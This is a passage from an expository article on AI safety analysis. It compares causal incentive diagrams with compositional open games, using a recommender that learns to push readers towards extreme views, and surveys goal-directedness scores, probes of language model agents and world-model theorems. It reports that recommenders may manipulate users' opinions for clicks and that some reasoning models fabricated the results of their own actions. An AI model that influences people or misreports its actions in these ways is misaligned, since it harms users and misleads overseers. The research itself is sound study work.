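An open game also makes predictions if the modeller claims that the players will be in equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has one solution with two selfish players and another with a single boss who maximises the total payoff, and Capucci and colleagues note that the two sets of solutions do not overlap. So if the modeller knows the payoffs and both prisoners cooperate, the model with two selfish players is wrong. If only one cooperates, both models are wrong.

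Other games are harder to test this way. If a firm stays out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a price war, nobody sees how the incumbent responds to entry. The modeller could find out how it would respond by making the firm enter. If the incumbent then shared the market, its strategy did not include a price war.

A selection function also applies in every context, so a modeller can change the payoffs and check each new prediction. In this respect an open game can be more specific than a game graph, which doesn't show whether the mouse likes or hates cheese. A mouse that hates cheese would refute an open game with argmax but not the game graph.

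After seeing the mouse avoid the cheese, the modeller can replace argmax with a selection function that picks the lowest payoff, or with one that accepts whatever the mouse did. The definition of a player allows either. Observations can therefore refute a particular open game, but not the claim that there is a player at a given place in it.

The causal analyst has less freedom, because the experimental results determine the labels. But after a negative result the analyst can always say, sometimes correctly, that the system hadn't learned of the change or needed more time.

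A compositional modeller can make the claim about players testable by fixing the rewards and the permitted selection functions in advance. If the modeller allows only maximisers with a tolerance below 0.1, for example, the ice cannot be a player rewarded when the mouse finds cheese. With p = 0.75, a mouse heading right has a 0.70 chance of finding cheese, and the ice could have made that chance 0.90.

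## What does each framework tell an analyst about a real AI system?

The causal framework can show that a system adapts to something its designers thought it would ignore. Compositional game theory can show what known players will do when a modeller connects them in a new way. An article recommender illustrates both uses, and how much an analyst must supply before using each framework.

### A recommender that predicts clicks

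Content recommenders may nudge users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict and so easier to supply with things they will click on. *Agent Incentives* proposed a remedy, which was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the clicks the user actually makes. The diagram has five variables:

- H₁, the user's opinion at the start
- M, the system's model of that opinion
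- D, the content it recommends
- H₂, the user's opinion after seeing the content
- U, the number of clicks predicted from M and D

The graph has an arrow from D to H₂ but none from H₂ to U, so the user's later opinion is not on a path from the decision to the utility. The 2021 analysis concluded that the system has no incentive to control how opinions change, and judged the design safe.

Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. Companies commonly get them by fitting a model to the clicks of past users, and those clicks partly reflect how the content changed people's opinions. Suppose a moderate article gets 4 clicks per reader over the following week. An extreme article gets 3 from each reader who keeps their views and 8 from each reader it converts. If it converts a share s of readers, a model fitted to this data will predict 3 + 5s clicks per reader for the extreme article.

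| Share converted (s) | Predicted clicks, moderate article | Predicted clicks, extreme article | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.5 | moderate |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | extreme |

The rows differ only in how people react to extreme articles. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from H̃₂, which sets how opinions change, to Ũ, which sets how the system predicts clicks. Another runs from Ũ to D̃, the system's decision rule. No arrow runs directly from H̃₂ to D̃, because changing H̃₂ doesn't change the decision rule while the click model stays fixed. The analyst therefore has to follow the whole path from H̃₂ through Ũ to D̃.

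The path also disappears if the analyst keeps only the final output. The arrow into Ũ is not a terminal edge, for the same reason as the arrow from the cheese dispenser to the floor, so Algorithm 2 drops it. The resulting game graph is the one from 2021. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust incentive analysis on such graphs only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They add that the 2021 analysis was probably meant for another way of predicting clicks. If that method doesn't learn from how past readers changed, the original conclusion can stand.

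Kenton and colleagues interpret the path as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. This needs qualifying, because the recommender has adapted to the behaviour of past readers. It gains nothing when today's reader changes their mind, and it would show the extreme article even to someone whose views never change. Even so, half of today's readers will change their views if s = 0.5. Like any frozen policy, the finished recommender wouldn't adapt to stubborn readers, so an experimenter testing the system has to collect new data, refit the click model and retrain the recommender.

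To build an open game of the same system, a modeller first has to name the recommender as a player, list its strategies (functions from M to articles), set its reward to predicted clicks and choose argmax as its selection function. They also have to decide whether the reader is a player or a fixed component. If they enter the click model as a fixed function that gives 4 for the moderate article and 5.5 for the extreme one, the game correctly predicts that the recommender will choose the extreme article, but nothing in the game connects the 5.5 to anybody's opinions.

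The connection appears only if the modeller adds a component that turns past readers' reactions into a click model. The game then gives an exact threshold of s = 0.2, above which the recommender switches to extreme articles. But a modeller would have to spot the problem first to know to add the component.

### What the causal test costs

Suppose a system has ten mechanisms with four possible settings each. An exhaustive check for everything that affects one of them, such as the recommender's decision rule, tries all 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of settings for the other nine. If each combination requires an hour of retraining, the check takes about 30 years on one machine. Checking all ten mechanisms takes ten times as long, and Algorithm 1 also varies the object-level variables. Each combination also needs many rounds of observation. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a mechanism with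 complete precision would take infinitely many.

An analyst can establish an arrow by comparing behaviour in two settings that differ in one mechanism, provided the change in behaviour isn't noise. Ruling out an arrow requires testing every combination of settings. Showing that a recommender responds to something therefore takes far fewer tests than showing that it doesn't, and a safety analyst usually hopes to show that it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster methods of causal discovery exist, though these usually need stronger assumptions. An analyst can also run far fewer tests by checking one suspicious path instead of the whole graph.

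Some of the experiments are easy to run on a finished model and others are close to impossible:

| Change | Feasibility | What a response would show |
|---|---|---|
| alter a simulated environment and describe the change in the prompt | cheap | the model adapts within its context |
| alter the environment and let the model find out | cheap, but a failure may only reflect limited ability | the model can learn of the change by itself |
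| retrain in an altered environment | practical for small models, very expensive for large ones | the model and its training adapt together |
| alter how real people form opinions | mostly impossible or unethical, so the analyst needs simulated users | the system adapts to how it influences people |

Nobody seems to have published results from running Algorithms 1 and 2 on a trained AI system. Kenton and colleagues reason about what the experiments would show in their examples, and MacDermott and colleagues described the algorithm in 2024 as theoretical and not applicable in practice. Causal Incentives, a research group that includes several of these researchers, distributes PyCID, a Python library for analysing influence diagrams, but the user has to supply the diagram.

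### Scoring goal-directedness

Researchers from the same circle have since developed measures that are easier to run. MacDermott and colleagues' score measures how much a supposed goal helps to predict a system's choices. They tried it in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. A program starts in the top left corner and gets 10 points in the top right corner, −10 on the cliff squares along the top row and −1 anywhere else. Each move has a 30% chance of being shifted one square further up by wind.

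In one experiment, the program followed a good policy but made a certain share of its moves at random. The researchers scored it against the true reward, then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted its moves.

| Random moves | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
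| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |

In another experiment, the program always played optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. The best utility the search found still scored between 32 and 36, because the program kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this well. But the search can miss the best utility. With a single goal square, the utility it found scored 34.3 on average, although the true reward scored 37.8.

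MacDermott and colleagues mention a recommender that an analyst might suspect of influencing users without knowing in which direction. If the recommender in the example always shows the extreme article, it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of converting readers. But it would get the same score if its engineers had programmed it to always show that article. Changing s and retraining would distinguish the two cases, because only a recommender that learns from clicks would change its policy.

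The choice of variables also limits what one can learn about language models. Any system that never randomises gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so scoring a language model on its own text would be pointless. The analyst must instead choose a variable that the text affects, and be able to run other policies in the same environment for comparison. One theorem makes the choice easier. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer variable, its score for the nearer variable is at least as high as its score for the distant outcome. An analyst who suspects that a system is pursuing a distant outcome can therefore look for evidence in how it affects the nearer variable.

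Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a lack of motivation from a lack of skill by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, the model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5. To estimate the 17 cm figure, the researchers had each model measure single blocks with no other task, then simulated thousands of towers chosen by a builder who made measurement errors of the same size.

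They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. One task was to build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of the model's actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not.

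The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a stable property of each model. The score also differs from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the others when it also had to work out which towers to build, so its goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed. Long contexts don't explain most of the gap between ability and performance, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

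These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. So a system could score low because it is effectively pursuing a different goal. The eight models are now several generations old, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they kept making up the results of their own actions.

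### Looking inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also examines a model's internal activity. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigates grids written out as text. The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each. About 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and about 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

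Some of the experiments resemble the cutting tests for terminal edges. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, so the key no longer helped it reach the goal. A model that had fetched the key only to open the door should now have ignored it, but this one still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up 67% of the time.

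Taken literally, the first cutting test suggests that the model values the key slightly for its own sake. The researchers suspect that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The second cutting test might help distinguish a habit from a goal. If the model still tried to move towards the key after being told that its moves no longer had any effect, it would not be doing so for the sake of the result.

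To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about three quarters of the time on grids 11 squares wide, and it located the model and the goal square to within two squares on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, so many of its failures may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a weak goal. This evidence is only suggestive, because the map predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did.

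It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Editing the model's activity in a single layer, at the positions the probe had read, didn't change its moves. Editing all the layers at once had an effect, but only at the positions that described the grid or came just before the model's answer. The probe therefore shows a correlation, and interventions haven't yet reliably shown that this information affects the model's moves.

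*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more general criticism that behavioural measures fail when goals are coarse or poorly specified, when there is uncertainty, or when several agents interact. The grid experiments avoid most of these difficulties by giving the model one clear goal and a full view of the grid, which few real tasks provide.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

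A probe may fail to find a model of the world in a system because the system has none. Several theorems now give conditions under which a system must contain such a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that does well after each of a large set of changes to its environment. In the tasks they cover, such as classifying images, the environment affects which choice is best, but the choice doesn't affect the environment. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, anyone who knows the agent's policy after every one of the changes to the environment can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility.

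For example, suppose an observer of the mouse on a dry floor doesn't know q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. The observer has someone move the cheese to the left in a share r of the rounds and lets the mouse learn of this. The cheese is now on the right with probability (1 − r)q. If the mouse switches to the left just as r passes 4/9, the observer can infer from its behaviour alone that (5/9)q = 0.5, so q = 0.9.

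A mouse that accepts a loss of up to 0.1 in its chance of finding cheese may switch too early or too late, so the observer's estimate is less precise and could be anything from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error grows in proportion to the loss. They also tried the method on a thousand simulated environments. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to running this kind of causal experiment on adaptive agents, although the agents were artificial. In their last theorem, they prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

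They connect the result to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, so it again matters whether the system includes its training. If engineers retrain the mouse-playing program after each change, the observer can recover q from the whole collection of trained programs. A single frozen program that always goes right doesn't contain that number. So if a system adapts only through retraining, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will find a causal model inside the finished network.

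Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that does apply to a single trained policy. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

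√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and see which it attempts. For example, one could tell the mouse on the ice to try going right 100 times and to land on the right either at most k times or more than k times, with a different opening move for each option. The value of k at which the mouse switches options shows how often it expects to slip.

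With P = 0.75, as on the original ice, the bound works out as follows:

| Longest goal (n) | Shortfall (δ) | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

An agent that can follow long instructions must know its environment well, even if it fails fairly often. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need this knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent performs perfectly, an observer can't usefully estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its policy.

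Their main theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never randomises, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly. Cifuentes also shows that less capable agents must contain a world model too.

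These results give an analyst reason to expect that a trained model contains this information if it is capable enough, and a way to extract it by asking the model questions, without inspecting the network's internals. They don't show where the information is stored or whether the model uses it to plan. They also don't reveal the model's goals, because the observer has to supply those. Under the theorem's assumptions, an assistant that could carry out long instructions about changing readers' opinions would need a good estimate of s, even if it never tried to change anyone's opinion.

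### Joining known players

Open games have found practical use mainly in economics. Jules Hedges, Philipp Zahn and others have built the open game engine, a Haskell programming library. A modeller writes each component as a short piece of code with inputs and outputs, connects the components, and proposes a strategy for every player. The software checks whether any player could gain by deviating and, if so, reports the better move. Modellers have applied it to auctions, and the company 20squares has used it to look for bad incentives in blockchain protocols. In these cases the analyst doesn't have to discover the players, because the design specifies who bids, who votes and who gets paid.

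In AI, this line of work has mostly described training methods, such as Q-learning and generative adversarial networks. Nobody seems to have published an open-game analysis of a particular trained AI system. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) announces a related project that uses lenses and other tools from category theory to describe agents that manage other agents. Its aims include policies that software can check the way it checks programs, and agents that may pursue a goal only after someone has certified that goal as safe. The paper describes work in progress and reports no tests on any system.

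The recommender shows what an open game could contribute. Suppose two platforms, A and B, have the same readers. Extreme articles on one platform convert 10% of readers, but extreme articles on both convert 50%. Readers who keep their views give a platform 4 clicks for a moderate article and 3 for an extreme one. Converted readers give it 2 and 8. The average clicks per reader, with A's listed first, are:

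| | B shows moderate | B shows extreme |
|---|---|---|
| A shows moderate | 4, 4 | 3.8, 3.5 |
| A shows extreme | 3.5, 3.8 | 5.5, 5.5 |

If an auditor tested either platform on readers who didn't use the other, it would choose moderate articles, which get 4 clicks compared with 3.5 for extreme ones. When the platforms share their readers, both showing moderate articles is still an equilibrium, but so is both showing extreme articles. In that second equilibrium, a platform that switched to moderate articles alone would drop from 5.5 clicks to 3.8. The modeller can find the second equilibrium by connecting the two recommenders to a new component for the readers, without changing either recommender.

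The modeller can also ask what would happen if one company bought both platforms and maximised total clicks. Regrouping the two players into one makes extreme articles on both platforms the only best choice, with 11 clicks in total against 8 for moderate ones. An influence diagram with the same numbers would give the same answers, but the open game lets the modeller reuse its parts. With either framework, the modeller needs to know the conversion rates and to be right that both platforms maximise clicks. If B's editors show moderate articles regardless of clicks, A's best choice is moderate articles too, and the extreme equilibrium disappears.
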